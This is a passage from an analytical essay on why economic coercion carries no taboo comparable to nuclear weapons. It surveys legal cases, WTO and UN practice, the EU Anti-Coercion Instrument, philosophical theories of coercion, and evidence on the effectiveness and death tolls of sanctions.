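The Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994 repeats the Helsinki Final Act's wording on economic coercion. Ukraine agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads left on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it.

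Russia cut off Ukraine's gas in January 2006 and January 2009. It described both as disputes over price and unpaid bills, and there was some truth in this, since Ukraine had been paying far less than Western Europe. The events of 2013 are harder to explain as ordinary commerce. That August, Russian customs officers held up nearly all Ukrainian goods at the border for several days, and a Kremlin adviser warned that this could become permanent if Ukraine signed an association agreement with the European Union. In November, President Viktor Yanukovych suspended preparations to sign. The following month, Russia offered Ukraine $15 billion in loans and cut the price of its gas by about a third. After protesters drove Yanukovych from power, Russia seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine called for consultations under the Budapest Memorandum, but Russia did not take part.

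Belarus received a memorandum with the same clause and complained that American sanctions violated it. In April 2013 the US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding. It added that the sanctions were in any case consistent with the promise, because they were meant to protect human rights and prevent the spread of weapons, not to gain an advantage for the United States. Almost any government could defend its sanctions this way, since few admit to acting only for their own benefit.

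### Nicaragua v. United States

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has ruled directly on economic pressure as a form of intervention in only one major case. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984, mainly because Washington had armed rebels against its left-wing government and mined its harbours. It also complained of economic measures. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent in 1983, and imposed a complete trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these measures were lawful on their own, but argued that together they systematically violated the rule on non-intervention.

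In its judgment of 27 June 1986 in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is wrongful when a state uses coercion on matters that another state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political and economic system and its foreign policy. The court found that the United States broke this rule by arming the contra rebels. It addressed the US economic measures against Nicaragua in a single sentence, saying it was "unable to regard such action on the economic plane" as a breach.

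The judges came closest to giving a reason when they later discussed a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce between the United States and Nicaragua. They wrote that a state need not continue trading for longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it. On this view, an embargo only withdraws trade that the target had no right to. But the 1956 treaty did give Nicaragua a right to trade, so the court held by 12 votes to 3 that the embargo had violated the treaty.

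Scholars disagree about the scope of the ruling on customary law. Some read it as a general finding that a state may coerce others by refusing to trade. Others stress that the court spoke only of the measures "here complained of". The court gave no test, so it is unclear whether it found the measures too mild, saw no demand attached to them, or thought that a refusal to trade can never count as coercion. The United States had also withdrawn from the case and did not argue this point. In a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*, Marko Milanovic defended a broader idea of coercion that can include a demand backed by a threat of serious economic harm.

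The case also left two questions open. The court did not rule on the OAS ban, because an American reservation prevented it from applying the UN and OAS charters. It did not consider secondary sanctions either, because the embargo of 1985 closed only the American market. The principle that no state has to trade does not obviously justify secondary sanctions, which interfere with trade between other countries. Critics usually object to them on the separate ground that the United States has no jurisdiction over such trade. Since 1996, European Union law has forbidden EU companies to comply with certain American secondary sanctions, including those on Cuba.

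Treaties like the 1956 treaty give a target more protection than customary law does, but a coercer can withdraw from them. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of food, medicine and aircraft safety parts to Iran. The court relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The American government announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

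### The security exception in trade law

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted much broader obligations. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a member may not normally ban imports from another member, raise tariffs above the limits it has agreed to, or treat one member's goods worse than another's. Most trade embargoes would break these rules without exceptions to them.

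The most important exception, Article XXI, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The words "which it considers" appear to let the member decide what is necessary. The 1956 treaty in the Nicaragua case had a security exception without those words. The judges noted the difference, decided for themselves whether the embargo was necessary, and concluded that it was not.

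For decades no panel of trade judges ruled on Article XXI. The first ruling came in April 2019 in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a case brought by Ukraine. From 2016 Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Lorries and trains had to detour through Belarus, and Russia barred some goods altogether. Russia argued that it alone could judge its security needs and that the panel had no power to review them. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, supported Russia on this point.

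The panel rejected the argument but still ruled for Russia. It divided the exception into parts:

1. Whether there is a war or other emergency is a question of fact, which a panel can decide. Armed conflict or a serious crisis counts, but political or economic differences are not enough.
2. Each member decides for itself what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith and not relabel a commercial interest as a security one.
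3. The member also decides what is necessary. A panel asks only whether the measure could plausibly have something to do with the emergency.

Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met the first condition, and the restrictions were close enough to the conflict to meet the third. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency. A state can therefore seize its neighbour's territory and then use the resulting crisis to justify restricting the neighbour's trade.

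The ruling still sets some limit, because a government cannot invoke security in an ordinary trade dispute, such as one over cheese. In December 2022 other panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium and for a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. The United States replied that such questions were not for the WTO to decide, and appealed. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its judges, so the panels' rulings have no legal force.

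### Votes on sanctions in the General Assembly

The UN uses the term "unilateral coercive measures" for sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. The General Assembly regularly passes resolutions condemning them. Most of Africa, Asia and Latin America votes in favour, while the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU's members vote against. In June 2025, for example, the Assembly voted by 116 to 51, with 6 abstentions, to make 4 December an International Day Against Unilateral Coercive Measures. The opponents include most of the states that control the hubs of world finance, so these resolutions are poor evidence of a ban in customary law.

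The annual resolution against the American embargo on Cuba used to have far broader support. According to Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026), it reached 191 votes in 2015 and again in 2017, and in 2016 even the United States abstained. In the last two years much of that support has gone:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
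| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Only the United States and Israel voted against the UN resolution condemning the US embargo on Cuba in 2024. Argentina, Hungary, North Macedonia, Paraguay and Ukraine joined them in 2025, according to United Nations records. Ukraine's grievance was that Cubans were fighting in Russia's army. On 28 October 2026, Germany and Italy abstained for the first time in many years, according to The Straits Times' *US gets more countries to oppose UN resolution condemning its Cuba embargo*. Latvia also abstained, as did Chile and Peru, which cited human rights in Cuba. Another 21 states did not vote. Support for Cuba was the lowest since 1995, when 117 states supported it, according to UA.News' *UN General Assembly calls on US to lift Cuba embargo* (2026).

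Support fell as the pressure on Cuba increased. In late January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on any country that supplied the island with oil. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. condemns U.S. economic embargo of Cuba* (2026) reports that this effectively cut off Cuba's fuel, and that the power cuts that followed disrupted cooking and the water supply. The United Nations' *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo* records that the Assembly had agreed earlier in the year, over American objections, to reopen its debate on the embargo because of these measures. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, denied that there was a blockade. He said that American companies had sold Cuba $876 million in goods in the first eight months of 2026. UA.News reports that about a quarter of a billion dollars of this was fuel.

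Washington lobbied hard for the result, and Cuba accused it of "pressure and blackmail", according to The Straits Times' *Cuba wins UN vote against US embargo with weakest backing* (2026). The EU also repeated its objection to the effects of American sanctions outside the United States, even though several of its members had stopped voting for the resolution. The vote therefore does not simply show growing approval of the embargo. But if governments opposed economic coercion as strongly as many of them oppose nuclear weapons, their dislike of the Cuban government would have mattered less. The resolution is not binding, and only the US Congress can lift the embargo.

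### Starvation and humanitarian aid

The firmest rule, the ban on starving civilians, applies only in war. For most of history, an army could lawfully starve a besieged town into surrender. In 1977 an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, banned the starvation of civilians as a method of warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes these treaties, considers the ban customary law, which would bind even states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran. Starving civilians on purpose is also a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, partly on this ground. Israel rejects the accusation.

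Naval blockades remain legal within limits. According to the San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law by a group of experts, a blockade is unlawful if its only purpose is to starve civilians, or if the harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The blockading state must also let relief supplies through when civilians are short of food. Much of the Allied blockade of Germany between 1914 and 1919 would have violated these rules. A government can still argue that it is trying to starve an army or cut off a state's revenue, and that civilian hunger is an unintended result.

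The ban on starvation does not apply to sanctions in peacetime, whatever their effect. In 1997 the UN committee that oversees the main treaty on economic and social rights said that states imposing sanctions must consider the target country's population. The committee's opinions are not binding, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

On 9 December 2022, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 2664, which created a standing exemption for humanitarian aid from all UN asset freezes. Aid organisations and the banks and suppliers they use may now provide the money, goods and services needed for humanitarian assistance or other basic human needs. Previously, they depended on exemptions for particular countries or had to ask permission case by case. Fourteen Council members voted for the resolution, and India, which abstained, worried that armed groups would set up false charities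 to exploit the exemption. For sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the Council at first limited the exemption to two years, but made it permanent in December 2024.

Member states must carry out such Council decisions, so the exemption has more legal weight than any Assembly declaration against sanctions. It does not cover sanctions that governments impose on their own, though the United States wrote similar exemptions into many of its programmes within two weeks, and Britain and the EU later did the same for some of theirs. It also does not require banks to handle payments, so it only partly solves over-compliance.

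### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has gone further than most governments in defining economic coercion in law. Its definition is in a regulation usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in December 2021. That month China was blocking imports from Lithuania, which had let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. The regulation entered into force on 27 December 2023, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/2675* (2023).

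Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) sets out the definition. Economic coercion exists when a foreign government applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state take, change, stop or avoid a particular act. The measure must thereby interfere with their "legitimate sovereign choices". A threat is enough, so the definition would cover a case like that of Colombia in 2025, in which the tariff never took effect. (It leaves aside the philosophical problem of distinguishing a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade.)

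Officials must also weigh how severe and frequent the pressure is, whether it forms part of a pattern, how far it intrudes on sovereignty, whether the foreign government first tried in good faith to settle the matter, and whether it has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as human rights or peace. The last criterion lets the EU condemn Chinese pressure on Lithuania without condemning its own sanctions on Russia. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes coercion partly a question of who has the better cause, which governments rarely agree on.

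The preamble to the regulation treats the 1970 declaration's ban on economic coercion as customary law. This is hard to reconcile with the Nicaragua judgment, or with EU members' votes against resolutions on unilateral coercive measures. The preamble narrows the claim to coercion above a certain threshold, which depends on the coercion's aims and means. The claim has a practical purpose because international law allows the victim of an unlawful act to take countermeasures, which means breaking its own obligations to the offender, in proportion to the injury, until the offender stops. The EU can therefore break its trade commitments to a coercer, including WTO rules, only if the coercion is unlawful.

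The procedure has several stages:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the member governments vote, to confirm this. Confirmation takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council should normally act within ten weeks.
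3. The EU asks the foreign government to stop, and offers to negotiate or go to arbitration.
4. If this fails, the Commission can impose tariffs, restrict imports, investment or services, or shut foreign companies out of public contracts, provided that a committee of member states agrees. The measures normally start within three months.

The Commission normally has up to six months to decide whether a response is justified, so the whole process could take about 15 months, though it can move faster.

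By late November 2026 the EU had never used the instrument, according to Denar.mk's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, which relays reporting by Politico. It came closest in January 2026, after Trump threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, and to put tariffs on European countries that opposed him. A tariff meant to make a state give up territory fits the definition about as well as any case could. The European Parliament called for using the instrument, but the Commission chose to negotiate, and Trump then softened his threats.

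*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Lukas Schaupp for the Global Trade Policy Observatory (GTPO), attributes this record to how few governments each case affects. GTPO counted 27 public cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The governments directly targeted or especially exposed never came close to a qualified majority. The broadest case involved seven, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Governments that have not been harmed are therefore asked to take the first step towards a trade war on another's behalf. The paper proposes that the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and that governments vote only on the response. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, likewise argue that the instrument is adequate and that the obstacle is political.

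In October 2026, France and Germany proposed reversing the voting rule so that the Commission could start countermeasures and only a qualified majority could block them. The Commission plans to present a package of new trade measures on 9 December. B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026) reports that one measure would let the Commission restrict access to the European market before completing an investigation. France and Germany called their proposal a "second strike", the term nuclear strategists use for retaliation after an attack. According to Denar.mk, officials in Brussels are looking for another name to avoid nuclear language.

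## Why economic coercion has no clear line to cross

The EU's procedure against economic coercion begins by asking whether any coercion has taken place, and its governments have yet to vote on that question in a single case. Nobody would need a vote to establish that a nuclear weapon had exploded. A common explanation for the missing taboo builds on this difference:

1. A taboo needs a clear line, meaning a boundary between permitted and forbidden acts that all sides can recognise without argument.
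2. Economic coercion shades into ordinary trade policy, so it has no clear line.
3. Therefore no taboo can attach to it.

Schelling's point that enemies can settle on "no nuclear weapons" without talking supports the claim that a taboo needs a clear line. The claim that trade policy lacks such a line comes from everyday experience, since governments constantly change tariffs, licences and subsidies, and most changes hurt somebody abroad. But some particular act of economic coercion might have a clear line even if coercion as a whole does not, just as there is a taboo on attacking with poison gas but not on war in general.

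### Threats, offers and baselines

Modern attempts to separate coercion from hard bargaining start with the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* simplifies his conditions as follows. The coercer wants to stop the target from doing something and announces a penalty that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it. The target believes the announcement and holds back, partly to avoid the penalty.

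Trump's tariff threat against Colombia in 2025 meets all these conditions. Nozick would call the American embargo on Cuba attempted coercion at most, because Cuba has not given in. A rule for governments would have to drop the condition that the target complies, because otherwise it would protect only countries that give in.

An ordinary offer has the same structure as a threat. A robber who says "your money or your life" attaches a bad consequence to not paying, and so does a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick tells threats and offers apart by comparing what happens if the recipient refuses with a baseline, which is how things would have gone without the proposal. The proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. Someone who refuses the robber gets hurt, which is worse than an ordinary walk home, while someone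 who refuses a travel agent has no holiday, as before.

It is hard to choose the baseline for telling a threat from an offer. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. That correctly makes the slave owner's proposal a threat, but in a trade dispute it would let the target decide whether it had been coerced.

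Another philosopher, Harry Frankfurt, objected that the expected course of events is an unstable guide. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) openly uses a moral baseline. He asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by threatening to violate their rights, and whether the recipient has any reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, an employer who threatens to dismiss a worker for shirking is not coercing the worker, because nobody has a right to be paid for not working.

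Governments disagree about what they owe one another, so they reach different answers when they apply the test. If a country has no right to another's trade unless a treaty grants it, as the Nicaragua judgment suggests, then most embargoes are not even threats in Wertheimer's sense. Someone who believes that rich countries owe poor ones access to medicine will set the baseline higher.

Some philosophers reject moral baselines altogether. In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener reports their argument that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone just as a robber is, even though the officer is in the right. They also call moral accounts circular. That would be a practical problem for a taboo, because if observers have to decide which government is in the right before they can call an act coercion, calling it coercion cannot help them decide.

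### Security, protection and coercion

Governments that agreed on a baseline could still disagree about motives. A government may restrict trade to keep a dangerous technology from an enemy, to protect its own producers, or to make another government change its behavior. The measure can look the same in all three cases, and the government may have all three reasons at once.

The EU's planned "kill switch" against China is an example. In a joint letter on 5 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany asked for a power to cut off access to the European market for countries that ignore calls to restore fair trade. According to The Straits Times' *Why a ‘killer switch’ to tackle Europe’s trade issues with China* (2026), the EU could use the power against a surge of imports, which would be protection, or against a country that cut off critical supplies,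 which would be a response to coercion. EU leaders asked the Commission for new trade tools later that month, before anyone had defined what would trigger a cut-off.

Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reports that China has threatened to retaliate. A threat to close the European market unless China changed its industrial policy would come close to the EU's own definition of economic coercion. The EU could reply that it had a legitimate concern about unfair trade, but China could cite a legitimate concern for most of its own measures too.

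China's tariffs on Australian barley show how hard motives can be to establish. China imposed them in May 2020, weeks after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The official reason was dumping, which means selling abroad at an unfairly low price. China had opened its dumping investigation in 2018, before the pandemic. But in November 2020 the Chinese embassy in Canberra gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances, including the call for an inquiry and Australia's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G network. By then China had also restricted several other Australian exports.

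Coercers cannot hide their motives completely, because a target has to know what they want in order to comply. A coercer can make its demand privately and deny it in public, but a coercive measure is still more likely to leave evidence of a demand than a measure meant only to protect farmers.

### Five cases

A neutral observer who knows what the governments have done and said in public, but not what officials said in private, would find some acts much easier to call coercion than others.

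Declining to sell a new product is the hardest form of economic pressure to condemn. The buyer is no worse off than the day before and usually has no right to the product. Even if the seller demands a political favour in return, most theories of coercion would call that an offer rather than a threat. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Kiener explains, thought an offer could coerce if the only alternative was unacceptable, as when a rich man offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment in return for sex with the mother. A country that needed a new vaccine during an epidemic might be in a similar position, though one that wanted a faster chip probably would not.

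It isn't always obvious whether a product is new to a buyer. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one of its most advanced chip-printing machines to a Chinese customer. The licence expired in 2019 before ASML had delivered the machine, and the government, under American pressure, did not renew it. China had never owned such a machine, but the customer had good reason to expect one.

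When a seller ends an existing supply, the buyer is clearly worse off, but the observer can't call it coercion on that basis alone, because a power company that disconnects a customer for not paying does the same. The observer would look for a demand and a broken contract. The Arab oil producers announced political conditions in 1973, so their embargo was plainly coercion. Russia's gas cut-off of 2006 is harder to judge, because Russia could present itself as Frankfurt's merchant.

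The observer would find it easier to judge a state that forbids third parties to supply the target. The threat of secondary sanctions fits Nozick's conditions almost exactly if a foreign bank gives in to it. A willing buyer and a willing seller have stopped trading because of a penalty imposed by someone else, even though the American government can reply that it has the right to grant or refuse access to its banks. The observer could call this coercion of the bank with some confidence and still think it justified, for example if it kept parts for nuclear weapons from reaching Iran.

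Freezing a central bank's reserves is easy to recognise because the bank suddenly cannot spend its money, but the purpose may be less obvious. When the United States and its allies froze Russia's reserves in February 2022, they said they wanted to deny Russia money it could use to soften the effect of other sanctions. In 2023 the G7 added a demand, saying that the assets would stay frozen until Russia paid for the damage to Ukraine. In Afghanistan, even the ownership of the money was disputed. The United States blocked about $7 billion in Afghan central bank assets after the Taliban took power in 2021, but it did not recognise the Taliban as the government.

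If a government openly stopped food and medicine to win a concession, nearly any observer would call it coercion. An American case from the 1970s comes close. Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, recalls in The Japan Times that the United States cut off food aid to Bangladesh during a famine because Bangladesh was trading with Cuba. (He dates this to 1973, but the famine was in 1974.) Bangladesh had been selling Cuba jute sacks. Bangladesh had no legal right to the grain, so on a strict view of rights the American condition was an offer rather than a threat. Few people would accept that description, presumably because they think starving people ought to be fed regardless of their government's trade with Cuba.

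Open cases like this are rare. More often, shortages come from over-compliance by banks and a lack of foreign currency. An observer could see empty pharmacies in the target country but find no order blocking the drugs.

### Four candidate lines

Governments could try to draw a line at departures from existing trade, interference with third parties, seizure of property or harm to civilian essentials. The five acts would cross these lines as follows:

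| Act | Departs from existing trade | Reaches third parties | Seizes property | Hits civilian essentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to sell a new product | No | No | No | Only if the product is essential |
| Ending an existing supply | Yes | No | No | Depends on the product |
| Forbidding third parties to supply | Usually | Yes | No | Depends on the product |
| Freezing reserves | Yes | No | Temporarily | Indirectly |
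| Stopping food and medicine | Yes | Sometimes | No | Yes |

A ban on departures from existing trade could be checked against customs records, but it would forbid far too much. Every tariff increase or withdrawn discount would break it. It would also allow old injustices to continue, as the slave case suggests. The American embargo on Cuba is more than sixty years old, so it no longer departs from existing trade, and a promise to lift it in return for elections would count as an offer rather than a threat. Governments might also hesitate to start supplying anything they could not later stop supplying.

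A rule against interfering with third parties would be easier to apply, because a state that imposes secondary sanctions has to specify whom they cover so that foreign companies know what to avoid. The rule would also leave each state free to choose its own trading partners. The main objection is that it would restrain some countries much more than others. The United States needs the cooperation of foreign banks and chipmakers to cut a country off, but China produces almost all the world's gallium and could withhold it without anyone's help. Some cases would also be borderline, because arms exporters routinely forbid their customers to resell weapons.

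The distinction between freezing a country's reserves and confiscating them is a weak line. Governments already recognize it, property has a long history of legal protection, and most people can tell when someone has taken it. But the EU has held back from confiscating Russia's reserves mainly because of the legal and financial risks, not out of revulsion. A freeze that lasts for decades may also differ little from confiscation. And the line would not protect a poor country that had few reserves but depended on imported wheat.

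The fourth line comes closest to what people find repugnant, and governments have accepted parts of it, such as the ban on starving civilians in war and the exemption for aid in UN sanctions. A short list of protected goods, such as food and medicine, would be clear enough, but it would omit the electricity that hospitals need, the fertiliser that farmers need and the spare parts that water pumps need. It would also omit fuel, and Cuba's power cuts in 2026 followed a loss of fuel. A longer list would leave governments fewer goods to sanction and give them more items to dispute. No list would help a country that could not pay for the goods.

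None of the four lines would work as the nuclear one does, because the clearest leave out much of the suffering, and the one that addresses suffering is hard to apply. But confiscating reserves and imposing secondary sanctions are both recognisable acts, so a taboo could attach to them. Basu gives an even clearer example, which could not be mistaken for trade policy. A powerful country could print a poorer one's currency and scatter the notes over its cities to cause hyperinflation. He wants governments to prohibit this formally.

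### Rajan's proposal

The economist Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, suggested limits that do not depend on a single line. He supported the sanctions on Russia, but argued in Diplomatic Courier's *Economic Weapons of Mass Destruction* in March 2022 that sanctions "fully unleashed" are such weapons. They destroy firms, livelihoods and even lives, and harm the innocent along with the guilty. He feared that governments would use them too often because they seem bloodless and few norms govern them.

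Rajan proposed that no country should use economic weapons alone, and that more destructive measures should need a broader consensus. Measures against the assets of an aggressor's elite would need the least agreement. Attacks on a country's currency or financial system would need the most, because they can turn middle-class liberals into angry nationalists. The consensus would have to be voluntary, since a state could otherwise use secondary sanctions to force others to join. He suggested talks on "economic arms control" as a first step.

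The scheme's attraction is that governments would not have to agree on where trade policy ends and coercion begins, though they would still have to agree on how destructive each measure was. Basu, who also wants rules for economic warfare, wrote the following month that there was no well-defined list of instruments and no credible estimate of the damage each would cause. The first forecasts for Russia's economy in 2022 were much too pessimistic, so a committee using expected harm might well have ranked measures in the wrong order.

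Basu also wanted the United States to punish countries that bought Russian oil, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary consensus. He reasoned that if one large buyer boycotts a seller, the seller finds other customers, whose former suppliers then sell to the boycotter. The oil travels further and costs somewhat more, but the seller loses little. If he is right, a voluntary coalition may be too small to hurt a large oil exporter, and a government that followed Rajan's rule would often have to accept failure.

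A requirement to consult widely could defeat a freeze by giving the target time to move its money. The allies announced the freeze on Russia's reserves on a Saturday, two days after the invasion. It is also unclear whose agreement would count. The countries that froze the reserves included most of the world's rich democracies, and they might consider that a broad consensus. The freeze would not have happened if China and India had been required to agree.

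Measures with broad support can still be harsh. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 by 13 votes to none, with two abstentions, and they became some of the harshest of the century. Requiring consensus may make sanctions rarer, but it can also ease governments' consciences about using them. Rajan expected rich countries to be reluctant to limit powers they had only just discovered, but he hoped that fear of a divided world economy would persuade them.

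### Stigma without a clear line

A taboo probably does not need a clear line. Torture carries a strong stigma, but the UN convention of 1984 defines it partly by "severe" pain or suffering, and nobody can measure severity exactly. Courts have had to decide case by case what counts as torture, and the stigma has survived even as the boundary has moved. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights held that hooding prisoners and depriving them of sleep, as British interrogators had done in Northern Ireland, was inhuman treatment but not torture. In 1999 it found that French police had tortured a suspect by beating him, and warned that acts it had once classed only as inhuman might count as torture in future.

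The need to prove motive doesn't always prevent a strong norm either. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, which is harder to prove than an intent to win a trade dispute, but few accusations are more shameful. Courts also deal regularly with coercion between individuals, and Wertheimer based his theory on American law on contracts, plea bargains and blackmail. Like economic coercion, blackmail can combine acts that are lawful on their own. A person may report a crime and may ask for money, but commits an offence by threatening to report the crime unless someone pays.

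The comparison with torture also shows how vagueness weakens a norm. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. American interrogators then used methods that most other governments would have called torture. Without a clear line, a taboo depends heavily on someone with the authority to reject such arguments.

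No international court regularly rules on what counts as economic coercion. The International Court of Justice dealt with it in one sentence in 1986, and the WTO has no working appeals body. The EU's definition is intentionally broad so that officials can judge case by case, according to *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, a note by the law firm Houthoff. A broad definition could work, as it has with torture, but only if somebody decides some cases. GTPO's proposal to let the European Commission determine whether coercion has occurred would probably produce decisions sooner. But the Commission acts for the alleged victim, so other countries would have little reason to accept its rulings.

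The nuclear line also depends partly on politics. A nuclear explosion is a distinct physical event, but people had to decide that this distinction mattered. Eisenhower and Dulles regretted the distinction, while antinuclear movements and non-nuclear states worked to strengthen it. For years the Soviet Union also treated peaceful nuclear explosions as a separate matter, setting off more than a hundred for purposes such as putting out gas fires and digging reservoirs.

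A similar effort could presumably have drawn a clear line at the recognisable economic acts. States that control hubs have had little reason to draw one, because a vague boundary leaves them free to use their power. The lack of a clear line may therefore be partly a result of the missing taboo as well as a cause of it.

The aftermath of the First World War suggests that a lack of clarity is not the main problem. Britain avoided formally declaring a blockade of Germany, but everyone understood that its navy was not just carrying out trade policy. Governments knew roughly what the blockade had done to civilians, and they still wrote economic isolation into the League of Nations Covenant.

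## Whether economic coercion is milder than force

The governments that wrote economic isolation into the League of Nations Covenant were comparing it with a war that had just killed about nine million soldiers. People probably still tolerate economic pressure mainly because they see it as the alternative to war. Its harm is also slow and dispersed, the leading states use it routinely, and no public movement has formed to abolish it. All of this may help explain why there is no taboo against it, but the argument often relies on figures for deaths and success that are less certain than the people quoting them admit.

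### An alternative to war

Sanctions looked like a "middle route" between diplomatic protest and fighting when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to The Nation's *Chokehold on the World*. Ruth Gibson of Stanford University led a study of how suspending foreign aid harms mothers and children, but she still told Think Global Health that sanctions are "an imperative tool to prevent or stop war".

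But people have defended atomic bombing in the same way. Truman's defenders say that Hiroshima saved the lives an invasion of Japan would have taken, and many Americans accepted similar reasoning in Sagan and Valentino's survey about an imaginary war with Iran. Leaders still developed a strong inhibition against nuclear weapons. A weapon can therefore become stigmatized even if it sometimes looks like the lesser evil.

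Sanctions also don't reliably replace war. The Security Council imposed them on Iraq in August 1990, and an American-led coalition attacked the following January. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, partly to restrain it. Japan decided to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor that December to keep the American fleet from interfering.

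### How often sanctions succeed

Sanctions can replace war only if they sometimes achieve what a war would. The best-known count of their successes is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Elliott and Barbara Oegg (third edition, 2007). It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the coercer got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. By this measure, about a third of the 204 episodes succeeded. The rate was about half for modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, but only about a fifth for attempts to stop a military adventure, where an alternative to war would be most useful.

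The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this was far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the book's 1990 edition. In his view, force had decided 18 of them. In Uganda, for example, American sanctions may have hurt Idi Amin's finances, but the Tanzanian army drove him out in 1979. Pape found no concession by the target in eight more cases, and judged six to be ordinary trade disputes and three to be unclear. That left five successes, less than 5 per cent of the 115 cases.

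Elliott replied that she and her colleagues had never claimed that sanctions worked alone. They had asked whether sanctions helped, while Pape asked whether sanctions could succeed without force. Pape's question is better for judging whether sanctions are an alternative to war. But he measured sanctions against complete success, and war often fails too. A fair comparison would need the success rate of the wars that governments might have fought instead, which nobody can observe.

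Both counts also have a selection effect, because they consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed. A target that is going to give in has good reason to do so when it hears the threat, as Colombia did in 2025, so sanctions are disproportionately imposed on targets that have already decided to resist. Suppose a government makes 100 threats and 40 targets concede at once. It then imposes sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those concede later. The imposed sanctions succeeded one time in three, but the policy as a whole succeeded 60 times out of 100.

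Daniel Drezner tested this idea in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), using American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. He found that disputes that ended at the threat stage produced larger concessions than those in which the United States imposed sanctions. These disputes were mostly about regulation, though, and a government that will change a labour law under threat may not give up territory. The selection effect probably means that economic coercion works more often than Hufbauer's one in three suggests, but it is much weaker evidence that coercion can stop wars.

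### Deaths from sanctions

The most provocative comparison with other weapons came from two political scientists, John and Karl Mueller. Mueller and Mueller (1999), in *Sanctions of Mass Destruction*, added up the deaths from what Western governments call weapons of mass destruction. They counted a little over 100,000 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki and, on a high estimate, 80,000 from gas in the First World War. With all other uses of chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles, the total came to well under 400,000. (They left out the Nazi gas chambers, and some estimates for the two Japanese cities are about twice as high as theirs.)

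Mueller and Mueller compared the deaths caused by weapons of mass destruction with those in Iraq, which had been under UN sanctions since 1990. Reports from UN agencies attributed to conditions there an extra 40,000 deaths a year among children under five and 50,000 among older people. Eight years at that rate would make about 720,000 deaths. Mueller and Mueller concluded that if the UN estimates were even roughly right, sanctions had probably contributed to more deaths in Iraq than all weapons of mass destruction had caused in history.

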